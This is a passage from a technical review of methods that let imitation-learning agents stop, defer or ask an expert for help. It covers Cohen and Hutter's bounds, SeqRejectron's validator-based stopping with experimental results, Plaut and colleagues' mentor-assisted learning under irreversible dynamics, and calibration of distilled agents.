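The formal guarantee limits how likely a bad event can become when the imitator replaces the demonstrator, but the limit is extremely loose. Take an easy case with two possible actions, 1,000 steps, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true model and α = 0.01. The bound is below 100% only for events that have less than one chance in 10^34,000 when the demonstrator acts. A step in the proof is more useful. As long as the true model remains among the plausible ones, the imitator makes any sequence of events at most

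(1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)…(1 + θ_t)

times as likely as the demonstrator would, where θ is the probability of asking at each step. If these probabilities add up to no more than 0.1 over some period, no event in it becomes more than about 11% likelier.

The guarantee also assumes that the true model of the demonstrator is on the list, which Cohen and Hutter consider unrealistic in many settings. The trainer must set α well below that model's prior weight without knowing which model it is.

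### Stopping when conditions change

The imitator can ask at any time, but some learners have to train on recordings and then work in new conditions. *Learning When to Stop* gives the example of a car that was trained on dry roads and should pull over when it meets a blizzard. The trainer has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the old conditions, but only of the situations the expert reached in the new ones, as in dashcam footage without the steering commands.

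The paper's method, SeqRejectron, gives the learner a policy that fits the old recordings, then picks a small set of other policies that also fit them, called validators. The learner stops as soon as any validator would act differently, because it can no longer tell from the recordings what the expert would do. If the policies choose actions at random, the learner adds up small differences in their action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a limit.

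For policies that make no random choices, the paper proves that the learner will rarely stop in the old conditions, and that in the new ones it will do nearly as well as the expert until it stops. With a million candidate policies, it takes about two million recordings of each kind to be 95% sure that the stopping rate and the learner's shortfall from the expert (as a share of the maximum) are both at most 10%.

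The experiments used only 30 recordings with actions and an approximate version of the method. When the learner stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how far these handovers closed the gap between a learner that never stopped and the expert, and how often the learner stopped in the old conditions.

| Task | New conditions | Share of gap closed | Stopped in old conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
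| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of their former torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Outside the pendulum task, it worked about as well to have the learner stop when enough policies in a larger pool disagreed, so choosing the validators carefully may not matter much. The method worked poorly when the change did not lead to unfamiliar situations. When the researchers shoved the walker once at the start, stopping closed none of the gap. In one version of Space Invaders, the learner handed over so late that the result was worse than if it had never stopped.

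The method needs recordings of the expert in the new conditions, which may not exist yet. It doesn't limit how often the learner stops in those conditions, and it assumes the expert can take over at any moment with no downside.

### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees try every kind of behavior, which makes sense only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster, no algorithm can tell which is which without outside help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the learner a mentor who can show what they would do in the learner's current situation.

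The learner first chooses an action. If the mentor has already shown that action in a similar enough situation, the learner takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor what to do and does that. It also asks at random times to keep learning. Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent and it never sees the same situation twice.

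The main assumption is that an action the mentor would take in one situation is about as safe in a very similar one. The learner must also be able to measure how similar two situations are, which can be difficult with images or text.

The share of steps at which the learner asks a question may fall very slowly. If T is the number of steps and d is the number of quantities that describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)). To halve the bound on the share, the learner has to run 16 times as long with one quantity and about four million times as long with ten. The share may fall faster in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

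### When the learner knows what to do but cannot do it

These three methods make the learner stop or ask when it is unsure what the expert would do. A less skilled learner can be certain what the expert would do and still be unable to do it. Suppose it has seen the demonstrator take the narrow road a thousand times. Cohen and Hutter's imitator would almost never ask at the fork, because every plausible model predicts the same turn. SeqRejectron's validators would all agree, and Plaut and colleagues' learner would recognize a familiar situation. All three would take the narrow road and crash on 5% of trips.

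The guarantees can still hold if the demonstrator only chooses actions and the learner always carries them out, because an action then has the same effect whoever chose it, as Cohen and Hutter require. But the imitator then performs about as well as a learner that always follows the demonstrator's choices, and that learner also crashes on 5% of trips. If the demonstrator instead takes the wheel when asked, the same action is safer when the demonstrator performs it, so Cohen and Hutter's assumption fails.

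*Learning When to Stop* extends its method to experts whose policy the learner cannot represent, but this does not solve the problem either. Let Δ be the probability that the best available policy differs from the expert's at some point in a run, under whichever conditions make this more likely. The bounds on the stopping rate and the extra cost grow with √Δ. If the trainer compares intended actions, the clumsy driver matches the expert and Δ is zero, even though the driver crashes. If the trainer compares actual movements of the wheel, the driver differs from the expert on nearly every trip, so Δ is close to 1 and the bounds are useless.

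It would help if the mentor recommended what suits the learner instead of what the mentor would do alone. Plaut and colleagues allow this because they do not require the mentor's advice to be optimal. If the mentor recommends the long road, the guarantee compares the learner with a learner that takes the long road.

The learner can also decide whether to ask by predicting its own results. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a rule under which a model hands over to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. In the two-road example, the learner expects to lose 60 minutes on the narrow road and 16 on the long one, while the demonstrator expects to lose 10.1 on the narrow road. The learner should hand over if doing so adds less than 5.9 minutes, and otherwise take the long road. It has to decide at the fork, since the demonstrator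 may be unable to save a car already sliding toward the edge.

### Whether a teacher's reliability estimates suit a smaller agent

To apply this rule, the learner needs a good estimate of its own chance of success. Reusing an estimator that is reliable for the teacher can be dangerous, because the learner may succeed less often at the same score. The review measures this danger as the largest difference, over all scores c, between c and the learner's actual success rate when the estimator gives that score. For example, if the learner succeeds in 60% of the cases scored at 0.9, the difference is at least 0.3, even if the teacher succeeds in exactly 90% of them.

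Such transfer is largely untested. The review's search ended on July 9, 2026, and none of the 120 papers in its main collection measured how well calibrated a distilled agent acting on its own was about completing whole tasks. On-policy distillation might help because the student trains on situations it reaches itself, but the review found no test of this either. Fitting the estimator to the student's own runs avoids relying on transfer, but takes many trials if failures are rare.

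When there are too few trials for a reliable estimate, the trainer can block whole classes of irreversible actions. An agent that cannot permanently delete files may still remove the wrong ones, but someone can restore them. This protection works even if the agent is certain it is right.
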